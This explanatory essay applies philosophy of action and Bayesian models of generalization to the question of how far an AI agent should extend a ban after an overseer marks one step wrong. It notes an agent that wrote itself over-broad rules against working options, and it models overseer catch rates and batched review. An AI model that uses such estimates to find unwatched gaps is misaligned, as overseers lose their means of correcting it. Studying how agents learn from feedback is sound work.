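# How broadly an AI agent should generalize from a step marked as wrong

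## What is left to infer once the faulty step is known?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking steps such as searching files, editing documents and sending messages. People who supervise agents often correct them one step at a time, marking a step as wrong and frequently giving no reason. A marked fault is a single step that an overseer, a user or a test has identified as wrong without saying which rule it broke. The agent still has to work out what else it must not do. The set of future actions it rules out is a ban, and the actions the ban covers are the ban's extension.

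How far an agent should generalize from a faulty step is a problem of inductive inference, the step from a few observed cases to a general rule. Psychologists have studied this problem in people for decades, and builders of AI agents now face it in practice. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a memory system that turns users' corrections into standing rules, and lists among the difficulties that a failure on one subject may or may not generalize to others.

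### One email, four readings

Suppose an agent is preparing a meeting between its company and a client. It books a room, collects the figures for discussion, and emails the draft budget to the client to read beforehand. The overseer marks the email as wrong and writes nothing more.

The agent can take that mark in at least four ways. An exact-act ban forbids only this action, emailing this draft to this client. It would be right if, say, the overseer had already sent the client the same draft. A tool ban forbids any use of email, which would be right if an intruder had got into the company's mail server that morning. An argument ban forbids any use of the thing the step acted on, here the draft budget (programmers call the inputs to a tool its arguments). It would be right if the draft contained a serious mistake. A purpose ban forbids any action that serves the same purpose in the same context,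 here letting the client see internal figures before the meeting. A company about to negotiate a price might well want to prevent that.

Three test actions separate the readings.

| Action | Exact-act ban | Tool ban | Argument ban | Purpose ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing the same draft to the client again | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Emailing the client an agenda | – | forbids | – | – |
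| Summarizing the budget on the internal wiki | – | – | forbids | – |
| Posting other internal figures in a channel shared with the client | – | – | – | forbids |

The agent can deduce only the top row. It can use "this step was wrong" to rule out any ban that doesn't cover the step, but all four do. The mark is also logically consistent with all eight combinations of right and wrong for the three test actions.

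### Why the mark does not pick a description

The difficulty is older than AI. Elizabeth Anscombe described it in *Intention* (1957), a founding work of the modern philosophy of action. Her example, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, is a man sawing a plank who is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a lot of sawdust. Sawing Smith's plank is the same action as sawing the plank, under another description. Miller's *Intentions and Consequences* starts from the claim that any action has, in principle, infinitely many true descriptions.

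If someone then says "that was wrong", they might be objecting to whose plank it was, to the noise, or to the use of oak. The speaker has pointed to an action that fits all of these descriptions.

Donald Davidson, the other philosopher associated with this view, gives the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, quotes Davidson's conclusion that the man does one thing, of which Davidson has given four descriptions. According to Hornsby's *Anomalousness*, Davidson insists on distinguishing an action from any description of it, because someone who confuses the two cannot see that "turning on the light" also applies to the flipping of the switch. An agent makes much the same mistake if it logs the fault as "send_email: wrong" and then treats the log entry as what the overseer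 objected to. Davidson also remarks, in a passage Pfeifer quotes, that redescribing an action may supply its motive, give its outcome or provide an evaluation. "Wrong" is a redescription of the evaluative kind, and it does not include the fact about the email that justified it.

The agent may not have known that fact. Anscombe's sawyer can know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is Smith's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his own father. The agent knew that it was emailing a file with "budget" in its name, but it may not have known that the finance department had yet to approve the figures. So the agent's own account of what it was trying to do can leave out the description that matters.

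Some philosophers deny that there is only one action here. Alvin Goldman counts flipping the switch and turning on the light as two, and one of his arguments concerns moral properties. The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) explains it with a man who repays a debt in silver dollars, which he knows the lender likes. Paying in silver dollars goes beyond duty but paying what he owes does not, so if the two were one act, it would both have and lack the same property. Defenders of the single act can reply that these sentences ascribe the property to the act only as described, so there is no contradiction.

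Goldman would count two simultaneous acts in the budget email, a harmless one (emailing the client) and a wrong one (disclosing the figures), and the overseer would have meant only the disclosure. The agent cannot tell from a flag on a log line which act the overseer meant, so it is just as uncertain about the act as it was about the description.

Imperial (2025), in *Rethinking Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe*, calls this the problem of relevant descriptions: an action can be good under one description and evil under another. Anscombe held that contraceptive intercourse and intercourse timed for infertile days are different kinds of act, even when the couples share the further aim of limiting their families. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner replied that she was picking the descriptions that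 gave her the outcome she wanted. Whether or not they were right about contraception, the same objection applies to an AI agent. An agent that finds the shared channel convenient can always find a true description of its fault that leaves the channel open ("I used email"). The choice of description therefore needs to be justified by something other than the act itself.

### Slots, ladders and 256 candidates

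The four readings are only a small sample of the possible bans, because an action's description has several slots and each can be filled more or less generally. Goldman noticed one way this happens, which he called augmentation generation. For example, someone goes for a run, goes for a run at a certain time, and goes for a run at that time and at a certain speed. In reverse order, these descriptions go from specific to general.

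For purposes, Anscombe's work supplies a ladder of another kind. Her best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down because he is operating a pump, and operates the pump because he is pumping water to a house. Asking "why?" again and again brings out an order of means and ends among the true descriptions. Each further end is one that more actions could serve, so the ladder again runs from narrow to wide. With four slots of four rungs, the budget email looks like this:

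| Rung | Tool | Argument | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send_email | this draft of the budget | this contact at the client | letting the client see internal figures before the meeting |
| 2 | any messaging tool | any version of the budget | anyone at the client | getting the client ready for the meeting |
| 3 | any tool that can carry material outside the company | any internal figures | anyone outside the company | preparing the meeting |
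| 4 | any tool | anything | anyone | any purpose |

A candidate ban takes one rung from each ladder, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 candidates. Every rung is true of the email, so the mark eliminates none of the candidates. The exact-act ban uses rung 1 in all four slots. The tool, argument and purpose bans each use rung 1 in their own slot and rung 4 in the other three.

A manager's actual rule probably lies somewhere in between. "Do not send internal figures to anyone outside the company" takes rung 3 for argument and recipient and rung 4 for tool and purpose. This rule and the purpose ban give the same results for the three test actions but differ for some others, such as sending the figures to a journalist. Some of the 256 descriptions also cover the same actions as each other. For example, once the purpose is to let the client see internal figures, it makes no difference whether the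 recipient slot reads "anyone at the client" or "anyone".

The share of candidates that forbid an action mostly reflects how someone happened to divide the ladders into rungs, not what the overseer wants. Of the 256 candidates, 72 (28 percent) forbid the post in the shared channel, assuming that its readers are other people at the client. Another action, emailing the agenda, is forbidden by 48 (19 percent), and 8 (3 percent) forbid the wiki summary, if it is there to brief colleagues for the meeting. Adding a rung for "any internal document" between "any internal figures" and "anything" brings the total to 320 candidates. The share that forbid the shared-channel post then rises to 34 percent and the share that forbid emailing the agenda falls to 15 percent, although the overseer has done nothing new. The agent therefore needs to weight the candidates, and the weights have to come from somewhere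 other than the list.

The list also differs from a simple taxonomy, where any two categories that contain the same thing are nested, one inside the other. A spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal, so someone who has seen one spaniel and wonders how far a new word extends only has to decide how broad a category it names. A tool ban and an argument ban can overlap without either containing the other. Both cover emailing the draft budget, but only the tool ban covers emailing the agenda, and only the argument ban covers the wiki summary. The 256 bans form 32,640 pairs, and going by the rungs alone, only 9,744 of them (about 30 percent) are nested. In the rest, each ban is wider than the other in some slot, so the agent can't choose between them by being more careful or taking the wider one.

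### Too broad and too narrow at once

A ban is over-broad if it forbids acceptable actions, and over-narrow if it allows actions that are wrong for the same reason as the marked fault. Suppose the overseer marked the step because of the coming negotiation, so the purpose ban is correct. An agent that adopts the exact-act ban will post other internal figures in the shared channel, so its ban is over-narrow. An agent that gives up all tools that can send material outside the company will keep those figures out of the channel, but it will never send the client an agenda, so its ban is over-broad.

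With the tool ban, the agent makes both mistakes, withholding the agenda, which it should share, and posting the figures, which it should not. This cannot happen when the possible bans are nested, each containing the next narrower one, because a ban can then be too narrow or too broad but not both. It happens easily when the bans only partly overlap, and gradually widening a ban along the wrong dimension does not fix it. The agent can widen "this draft of the budget" to "any version of the budget" and still post the other figures, while the wiki summary stays off limits under both bans.

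Which actions count as mistakes depends on why the overseer marked the step as wrong. If the problem had been the mail server, the agenda email would have been a mistake and the post in the shared channel would have been acceptable, at least as far as this fault goes.

When a ban is too narrow, the agent repeats the mistake in another form and somebody usually notices. An overly broad ban can go unnoticed for a long time, because the harm comes from what the agent doesn't do. For example, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saw one combination of ingredients fail in a game and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

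### A specimen of the forbidden, or an exception to the acceptable

The budget email can be filed as an example in two ways. If every action belongs to exactly one of two sets, the forbidden actions F and the acceptable actions A, then the email is both a positive example of F and a negative example of A. As statements about the email, "it is in F" and "it is not in A" are equivalent.

Describing the faulty actions (F) and describing the acceptable ones (A) stop being interchangeable once a learner has to generalize. One reason is that the two descriptions have different logical forms. A ban built from ladders is a conjunction, covering only actions that have this kind of tool and this kind of argument, and so on through the slots. The acceptable actions are all the others, so describing them directly takes a string of alternatives (some other tool, or some other argument, or some other recipient,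 or some other purpose). A learner that prefers simple descriptions will therefore generalize differently depending on whether it describes F or A.

The other reason is that a single example can give evidence about the size of the set it came from. If the agent treats the email only as a non-member of A, it can only rule out the versions of A that contain the email. If it treats the email as an example of F, it can also ask how likely this example was, given how many actions F contains. A random draw would pick this email with probability 1 in 10 if F had ten actions, and 1 in 1,000 if it had a thousand. The size principle, by which smaller sets gain probability when examples are random draws from the true set, relies on that comparison. The comparison may not fit the budget email, since nobody drew it from a list of forbidden actions. The agent sent it in the course of its work, and the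 overseer marked it afterwards.

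## How does Bayesian inference weigh a narrow ban against a broad one?

Bayesian inference gives every candidate ban a probability. It combines how plausible the ban was before the overseer marked anything with how likely the budget email would be if one step were drawn at random from those the ban covers.

Cognitive scientists built the model to explain how people and animals generalize. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) traces it to the psychologist Roger Shepard. He showed in 1987 that, across species, the probability of extending a lesson from one stimulus to another falls exponentially, as e^(−d), where d is the distance between them in "psychological space". Things that seem alike lie close together in this space.

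Shepard explained the curve with a Bayesian argument. A stimulus has some consequence, such as a berry making you ill, and an unknown set of stimuli shares it. The learner considers the many sets the berry might belong to and works out what share of their total probability belongs to sets that also contain a second berry. The more similar the two berries are, the more of these sets contain both. If the consequence is being forbidden, the unknown set is everything the ban covers.

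This account covered only generalization from one stimulus to another. As Peterson and Griffiths recount, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it in 2001 to learners who have seen several examples. They also assumed that the examples are random draws from the set being learned, so each further example affects how far the learner generalizes, even if it rules out no candidate set.

### Four bans over a hundred actions

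Suppose the agent is preparing meetings with several clients and could take 100 actions. Forty use email, ten use the draft budget, and eight let a client see internal figures before a meeting. These sets overlap, and all three include the marked email. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent considers only the four readings of the mark, not all 256 combinations of rungs, and assumes that exactly one reading is right.

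Bayesian inference treats each reading of the mark as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a prior, the probability the agent gives it before seeing the mark. In this invented example, the priors are 10 percent for the exact-act ban, 10 percent for the tool ban, 30 percent for the argument ban and 50 percent for the purpose ban. A real agent would have to base its priors on what overseers usually object to.

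The likelihood is the probability of seeing the marked faults if a given ban is the right one. Under strong sampling, where each fault is a random draw from the forbidden actions, a ban h that covers |h| actions gives each of them a chance of 1/|h|. For n independent draws that all fall under the ban, the chances multiply:

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

If the ban leaves out even one of the faults, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this formula the size principle in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* and use it to explain how people learn what words mean.

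Bayes' rule multiplies each ban's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products over all the bans:

P(h | examples) = P(examples | h) × P(h) / Σ P(examples | h′) × P(h′)

The result is the posterior, the probability of the ban given the evidence. For the purpose ban and one fault, the product is 0.50 × 1/8 = 0.0625. The four products add up to 0.195, so the posterior is 0.0625 / 0.195, or 32 percent.

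| Ban | Actions covered | Prior | Prior × likelihood, one fault | Posterior, one fault | Posterior, three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-act | 1 | 10% | 0.1000 | 51% | 0% |
| Tool | 40 | 10% | 0.0025 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Argument | 10 | 30% | 0.0300 | 15% | 23% |
| Purpose | 8 | 50% | 0.0625 | 32% | 76% |

In the last column, the agent has emailed the same draft to three clients and the overseer has marked all three emails as wrong. The exact-act ban is ruled out because it covers only one action. The tool ban covers all three emails but loses nearly all its probability, because if all email were forbidden, three random forbidden actions would hardly ever all be emails that send the budget to a client. Xu and Tenenbaum call this kind of evidence a suspicious coincidence.

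The odds of the purpose ban over the tool ban show how fast the coincidence builds up:

(0.50 / 0.10) × (40 / 8)^n = 5 × 5^n

The ratio of the priors and the ratio of the sizes are both 5. Each fault multiplies the odds by the ratio of the sizes, so the odds are 25 to 1 after one fault and 625 to 1 after three.

The odds of the purpose ban over the argument ban grow much more slowly, because the purpose ban is only a little smaller. After n faults they are 5/3 × 1.25^n, so the agent would need 11 faults of this kind to be 95 percent sure of the purpose ban. One approved action would be stronger evidence if the agent follows Xu and Tenenbaum's suggestion to give zero likelihood to any hypothesis that includes a known counterexample. If the overseer allows the budget summary on the internal wiki, that rules out the argument ban, and the three faults then make the purpose ban 99.8 percent probable.

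### Judging an action without choosing a ban

The agent can judge a new action without first choosing one ban. It can add up the posterior probabilities of all the bans that cover the action, a method called hypothesis averaging.

| New action | Bans that cover it | Chance it is forbidden, one fault | Chance it is forbidden, three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing the draft to yet another client | tool, argument, purpose | 49% | 100% |
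| Posting the draft in a channel shared with the client | argument, purpose | 47% | 99.9% |
| Posting other internal figures in that channel | purpose | 32% | 76% |
| Summarizing the budget on the internal wiki | argument | 15% | 23% |
| Emailing the client an agenda | tool | 1% | 0.1% |

If the agent kept only the most probable ban, it would lose most of this information. After one fault, it would adopt the exact-act ban and treat emailing the draft to a second client as allowed, despite calculating a 49 percent chance that this is forbidden. After three faults, it would adopt the purpose ban and treat the wiki summary as allowed, despite a 23 percent chance that it isn't. Whether 23 percent is low enough to go ahead depends on how bad a mistake would be, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

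### One fault and the narrowest ban

The first fault raises the probability of the exact-act ban from 10 percent to 51 percent and lowers the probability of the purpose ban, which would also forbid posting other internal figures in the shared channel, from 50 percent to 32 percent. Oddly, the overseer's objection to one disclosure makes the agent more willing to post those other figures.

The arithmetic is right, given the assumptions. If only one action is forbidden, a random draw from the forbidden actions is certain to produce it, so the exact-act ban has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. After one fault, the exact-act ban is more probable than the purpose ban unless its prior is less than an eighth of the purpose ban's, which here means below 6.25 percent.

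More faults don't solve the problem if the agent can also think up more bans. Suppose it adds a ban on exactly the three marked emails. That ban covers three actions, so its likelihood after three faults is 1/27, compared with 1/512 for the purpose ban. It would come out ahead even if its prior were 3 percent and the purpose ban's were 50 percent. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gives every possible set the same prior will always prefer the set that contains only the examples, and so will never generalize.

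So the prior has to concentrate on a fairly small number of natural sets, which gets harder when a program generates the candidates. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum propose a way to build flexible hypothesis spaces automatically. They balance the prior against the likelihood to keep the learner from generalizing too little or too much.

### What people do with one example and with three

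Adults who learn a new word from one example generalize it beyond the narrowest possible meaning. In experiments published in 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum used categories at three levels. A Dalmatian, for example, belongs to a subordinate category (Dalmatians), a basic-level category (dogs) and a superordinate category (animals). "Basic level" is psychologists' term for the mid-level categories people normally use to name things.

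In the first experiment, 22 students from MIT and Stanford helped a puppet that spoke a foreign language. They saw either one object with a made-up name ("Here is a fep") or three, which were all Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals. Then they picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks as the named objects.

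In another of the experiments, 36 three- and four-year-olds saw toys. The experimenter picked up ten test objects one at a time and asked, "Is this a fep?" The table gives the percentage of test objects that each group accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples | Basic-level matches, adults | Basic-level matches, children | Superordinate matches, adults | Superordinate matches, children |
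|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76 | 40 | 9 | 17 |
| Three from one subordinate category | 16 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Three from one basic-level category | 91 | 75 | 4 | 8 |
| Three from one superordinate category | 91 | 88 | 87 | 62 |

The suspicious coincidence explains the drop from 76 percent to 16. Three Dalmatians fit every category that one Dalmatian fits, so a learner who only crossed off refuted meanings would have no reason to narrow the word. Seeing three different dogs instead made adults more confident that the word covers all dogs. An earlier version, in which children chose freely among 24 toys, showed the same pattern but with noisier results.

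In the children's one-example condition, the experimenter named the single toy three times, so that both groups heard the word equally often. Hearing one toy named three times did not narrow the word's meaning the way hearing three toys named did. Likewise, an agent whose monitoring software raises three alerts about one email has seen only one fault. If it counted the alerts as three independent draws, it would put 99 percent probability on the exact-act ban.

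### A tree of categories, and a prior that adults seem to have learned

To compare the model with these results, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a size and a prior for each possible meaning. They asked the adults to rate the similarity of pairs of objects from 1 to 9, then used a clustering procedure to arrange the objects in a tree. Each branching point, or node, groups objects and counts as one hypothesis. The node for Dalmatians lies under the one for dogs, which lies under the ones for mammals and animals.

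A node's height in the tree is the average dissimilarity of the objects below it, and it served as a proxy for the category's size. The likelihood was therefore (1 / (height + 0.05))^n, where 0.05 keeps it finite at the bottom of the tree. The prior was the length of the branch connecting a node to the next one up, which is long when a category is very different from its surroundings.

The branch lengths keep the size principle from picking out silly categories. For instance, the tree has a node for dogs with a lot of white on their bodies. It's slightly smaller than the node for all dogs, so it has a higher likelihood whenever the examples fit it. But its prior is proportional to 0.023, compared with 0.131 for all dogs, which more than makes up for the difference in size. An agent needs similar protection against bans such as "sending files with 'budget' in the name on a Tuesday", which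 may fit the marked faults while covering very few actions.

With this prior, the model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89, but the model extended words too little from a single example. Xu and Tenenbaum then multiplied the priors of the three basic-level categories (dog, truck and pepper) by 10, and the correlation rose to 0.99. They had chosen the factor to fit the data, which consisted of only twelve averages, so the near-perfect match is less impressive than it looks. The children's data are more informative, and there the larger priors brought no improvement, with a correlation of 0.91 without them and 0.89 with them.

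If that is right, adults generalize from one Dalmatian to all dogs because they have learned how speakers usually use nouns; the Dalmatian itself gives them little reason to. Bans have no equally obvious middle level of generality, so an agent would have to learn one to generalize sensibly from a single fault.

When Xu and Tenenbaum removed the size principle, the model still generalized in a graded way from one example but failed to narrow properly after three. When they replaced hypothesis averaging with the single most probable meaning, the model did narrow, but it gave all-or-nothing answers and generalized from three different dogs exactly as it did from one. They also tested a learner that always takes the smallest category consistent with the examples, which did reasonably well with three examples but was far too cautious with one.

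Tool bans and argument bans overlap without one containing the other, unlike animal categories, which are nested. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss a case closer to the agent's, in which a new word for something in a furniture store could name a kind of object (chair) or a material (wood). In a study they describe, Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell (2002) showed people things made of an unfamiliar material and asked whether to call one "a blicket", which suggests an object, or "some blicket", which suggests a substance. People took a single irregularly shaped thing to be a substance, but switched to the object reading when they saw several with the same irregular shape.

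Xu and Tenenbaum explain the switch by the size of the categories. People distinguish more shapes than materials, so a category based on one shape is smaller than one based on one material, and random pieces of a material would seldom share an odd shape. They sketch this explanation but don't fit it to data. If they are right, a learner can use the size principle to decide in which direction to generalize, as well as how far. The agent has to work out the direction when its candidate bans overlap.

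### Does the order of the examples explain the effect?

The narrowing after three examples could have a simpler cause than reasoning about samples. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, report an alternative that Spencer, Perone, Smith and Samuelson proposed in 2011. On their account, people who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them and notice what they have in common. They then remember those specific features and use the word narrowly. Spencer and colleagues tested this by showing the examples one at a time, for a second each. The effect reversed, and people extended the word to other dogs more often after three Dalmatians than after one.

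The two teams' experiments also differed in less obvious ways. Lewis and Frank ran 12 versions online, with 50 participants each, and varied the timing, the trials' order and grouping, and whether the one-example and three-example trials used the same word. They reproduced both findings. Two repetitions of Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure gave large narrowing effects of 1.27 and 1.20 standard deviations, and a repetition of Spencer and colleagues' procedure gave a reversal of 0.43.

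The order of the trials explained most of the disagreement. When the one-example trials came first, the effect was large even if people saw the examples one at a time (1.24 to 1.43). When the three-example trials came first, there was no effect with simultaneous examples and a small reversal with sequential ones. So showing the examples one at a time doesn't remove the effect, contrary to the comparison account.

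Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three green peppers treat the next single pepper as a fourth example. They would then generalize narrowly on both kinds of trial, and the difference between the trials would disappear. This is plausible, but Lewis and Frank proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't easily fit one finding. A new word on the later trial should start a new count, but it made no difference. They point out that participants, who were never tested on the words, may not have been paying attention to them. They call their explanation for the reversal with sequential examples highly speculative.

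An agent that keeps a log of past corrections is in much the same position as those participants. When the overseer marks another budget email, the agent must decide whether this is the fourth fault in an old series or the first in a new one. That decision alone determines which ban comes out ahead. Counting the fault as the fourth raises the probability of the purpose ban from 76 percent to 80, while counting it as the first puts the exact-act ban in the lead at 51 percent.

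### Do smaller sets really count for more?

Peterson and Griffiths looked for the size principle outside word learning, in judgments of similarity. They treated each feature of an object, such as "has wings", as a hypothesis that picks out all the objects with that feature. In the model they used, the similarity of two objects is the sum of the weights of the features they share. If the size principle holds and the priors are roughly equal, the weight w of a feature that |h| objects have should be proportional to 1/|h|. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with a slope of −1:

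log w = −log |h| + c

They estimated the weights by regression from people's similarity ratings and compared them with the sizes of the features. Across 15 categories of words, such as birds, tools and clothing, the correlation averaged −0.43, and it was negative in every category. In 17 other data sets it averaged −0.63, but most of those had fewer than ten usable features, and one showed no relation. For photographs, they took the features from a neural network trained to recognize images, and the correlations in five categories ranged from −0.32 to −0.48.

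Rarer features seem to carry more weight, although the fit to the exact formula is loose. The slopes differed widely even between almost identical data sets, and Peterson and Griffiths could not find out why. The regression also gave most features a weight of zero, and the comparison left these out.

It is less clear that random sampling explains the pattern. As Peterson and Griffiths acknowledge, Navarro and Perfors had derived the same relation between size and weight in 2010 without assuming any sampling. The relation follows because their learner looks for features shared by things that closely resemble each other, since such features summarize the world efficiently. The correlations therefore can't show that people treat examples as random draws.

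### People and language models in the number game

In the number game, players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers from 1 to 100 fit it. Someone shown 60 might think of even numbers, multiples of 5, or numbers close to 60. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, took people's published answers for 255 sets of one to four examples and put the same questions to o1-mini, an OpenAI language model.

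The researchers compared the answers of people and o1-mini with those of a Bayesian model whose hypotheses included mathematical rules and every interval between 1 and 100. Then they altered the Bayesian model to see which parts mattered. The figures below measure how far its answers were from those of people and of o1-mini, from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
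|---|---|---|
| Full model with standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model with the preference for rules fitted | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable concept only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Concept with the highest likelihood only, no priors | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Removing the size principle from the model hardly changed its fit to people's judgments, whereas removing the priors or the averaging made the fit much worse. The size principle was central to the word-learning results, so how much it adds evidently depends on the task. In this task, people's prior ideas about numbers mattered more.

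o1-mini showed nearly the opposite pattern. The version without priors came closest, mainly because of the trials with a single example. When shown only the number 10 or 43, o1-mini accepted almost no other number, while people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a rule. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people were.

A learner that ignores priors and maximizes likelihood will always choose the smallest set that contains the examples. For one number, that is the set containing only that number, and for one marked email, it is the exact-act ban. The other three models that Bazigaran and Sohn tried (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B) generalized even less systematically. But all four models date from 2024, and judging numbers is very different from working out what an overseer objects to, so these results don't establish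 that today's agents treat corrections as exact-act bans.

### Was the email a random draw?

The probability of the exact-act ban rises from 10 percent to 51 percent only because the calculation assumes strong sampling. Under weak sampling, where the email arose for other reasons and the overseer then labeled it, all four bans fit the label equally well and their probabilities stay at the priors.

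People seem to notice whether a teacher chose the examples. In a related study, Xu and Tenenbaum showed learners one named object and asked them to pick two more, with a sticker for the children if both were right. The learners picked objects very like the first, and the experimenter confirmed their choices. This gave them essentially the same three examples as learners whose teacher had chosen all three, but they extended the word to the whole basic-level category, while the teacher's group kept to the subordinate one. The budget email looks more like one of the learners' own picks than a teacher's example.

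## What does the way a fault was marked tell the agent?

The agent sent the budget email for its own reasons and the overseer labeled it afterwards, so weak sampling describes the mark better than strong sampling does. The likelihood is then the chance that the agent sends the email, multiplied by the chance that the overseer marks it, given that it is forbidden. The first chance depends on the agent's task and not on what is forbidden, so it is the same under every ban. The second is also the same, because all four bans forbid the email. Both therefore cancel out in Bayes' rule, and the mark leaves the four bans at their priors of 10, 10, 30 and 50 percent.

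This makes a large difference to what the agent should expect.

| New action | Chance it is forbidden, strong sampling | Chance it is forbidden, weak sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing the draft to another client | 49% | 90% |
| Posting the draft in a channel shared with the client | 47% | 80% |
| Posting other internal figures in that channel | 32% | 50% |
| Summarizing the budget on the internal wiki | 15% | 30% |
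| Emailing the client an agenda | 1% | 10% |

Weak sampling removes the odd result in which an objection to one disclosure made the agent more willing to make others. But the agent also learns much less from repetition. Under strong sampling, three marked budget emails raised the probability of the purpose ban to 76 percent. Under weak sampling, they rule out the exact-act ban and leave the tool ban at 11 percent, the argument ban at 33 percent and the purpose ban at 56 percent. More emails of the same kind would not change these probabilities.

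Strong sampling fits some situations, such as when a manager picks three of last year's confidentiality breaches at random and shows them to the agent. Marks on the agent's own latest steps seldom come about that way.

People seem to make the same distinction when someone corrects their own attempts. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small artificial language with four verbs and three possible word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order, always correctly, six times in another, always as an error, and never in the third. Half of the 22 participants heard the correct sentences from an adult who was always right and the errors from a child who was always wrong. The other half saw the same sentences, guessed whether each was grammatical, and then learned whether they had guessed correctly.

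Participants who had listened to a speaker overwhelmingly rejected the verb in the missing order, since the speaker would presumably have used that order at some point if it were allowed. Most of those who had received feedback on their guesses accepted it. They had no reason to think that anyone had picked the sentences to represent the language, so they went by what the other verbs could do. Hsu and Griffiths found the same difference with a larger set of verbs (50 participants) and with rules about contractions (80 participants).

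Those who received feedback had still noticed the gap. When they produced sentences in the first experiment, they used the missing order with that verb only 20 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the other group. But they didn't conclude from its absence that it was forbidden. However, the people who listened to a speaker also heard the child's errors, which may have made them more inclined to reject things in general. When Hsu and Griffiths left the errors out, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

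Like the people who received feedback, an agent can't infer anything from the absence of marks on actions it has never taken. How it treats those actions depends on its closure principle, the default it applies to actions that no known rule mentions. However, the participants got an answer to every guess, while an agent gets no response to most of its steps.

### Ten emails that drew no mark

Suppose the agent had sent ten other emails with agendas, room bookings and travel details before the budget email, and the overseer had marked none of them. The exact-act, argument and purpose bans allow all ten, so the overseer would have had nothing to mark. The tool ban forbids them, so if it is the right one, the overseer missed ten violations in a row.

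How likely that is depends on her catch rate c, the share of violations that she notices and marks. If she catches each one independently, the chance that she marks none of n violations is

P(no marks | n violations) = (1 − c)^n

With a catch rate of 10 percent, the chance that ten faults all go unmarked is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The agent multiplies the tool ban's prior by 0.35, leaves the other three priors unchanged, and rescales all four so that they sum to 1.

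| Catch rate | Exact-act | Tool | Argument | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (nobody is looking) | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 32.1% | 53.5% |
| 80% | 11.1% | about 1 in 90 million | 33.3% | 55.6% |

The lack of a mark is evidence that a step was acceptable only to the extent that the overseer was checking for faults. If an overseer catches 10 percent of violations, it takes 16 unmarked emails to provide as much evidence as one email left unmarked by an overseer who catches 80 percent.

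The same reasoning applies to the other bans. If the agent once summarized the budget on the internal wiki and the overseer didn't mark it as wrong, that alone lowers the probability of the argument ban from 30 percent to 28 percent with the less attentive overseer and to 8 percent with the more attentive one. Explicit approval would have ruled that ban out. An agent that records unmarked steps as approved therefore can't distinguish steps the overseer approved from steps she may not have seen.

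An agent can sometimes estimate the catch rate from its own log. Suppose a written company rule requires copying the account manager on every email to a client, and the agent finds that it forgot 20 times. If the overseer marked two of those lapses, her catch rate for that kind of violation is about 10 percent. It may be higher for violations that matter more to her.

The formula also assumes that she catches or misses each email independently, but real reviewing often comes in batches. An overseer who reads the whole log on one day in ten and marks every violation in it also catches 10 percent of violations. But if the ten emails all went out on the same day, the chance that she missed all of them is 0.9 rather than 0.35, and the probability of the tool ban falls only to 9.1 percent. If they went out on the day of the budget email, she was evidently reading the log, so her silence about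 them rules out the tool ban.

Catch rates also change over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) notes that people who train a learner give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they tire or because the learner has improved. In the paper's experiment, people rated each move of a virtual dog whose behavior the researchers had programmed in advance. They tended to rate the same move positively if the dog had behaved badly before and negatively otherwise. So an overseer may leave a bad step unmarked because it is better than she has come to expect, or mark a tolerable one because the agent usually does better. The agent should treat an unmarked step as weaker evidence that the step was fine late in a long working relationship than in the first week.

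### An overseer who reads only the email log

An overseer may also look carefully in only one place. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) studied how people reason from evidence that was filtered before they saw it. They describe the filter as a function S(d), which is 1 if an observation d can reach the learner and 0 if it can't. The same observations can support different conclusions, depending on what the filter would have let through.

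In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 100 students explored an imaginary island and saw 20 small birds that all had "plaxium blood". Some learned that the expedition only had time to sample small birds (category sampling). Others learned that it collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium (property sampling). Students who knew about the plaxium test were less willing to extend the property to other animals. If lizards and ostriches had plaxium blood, an expedition that tested for it should have found some of them, whereas one that collected only small birds would have missed them anyway.

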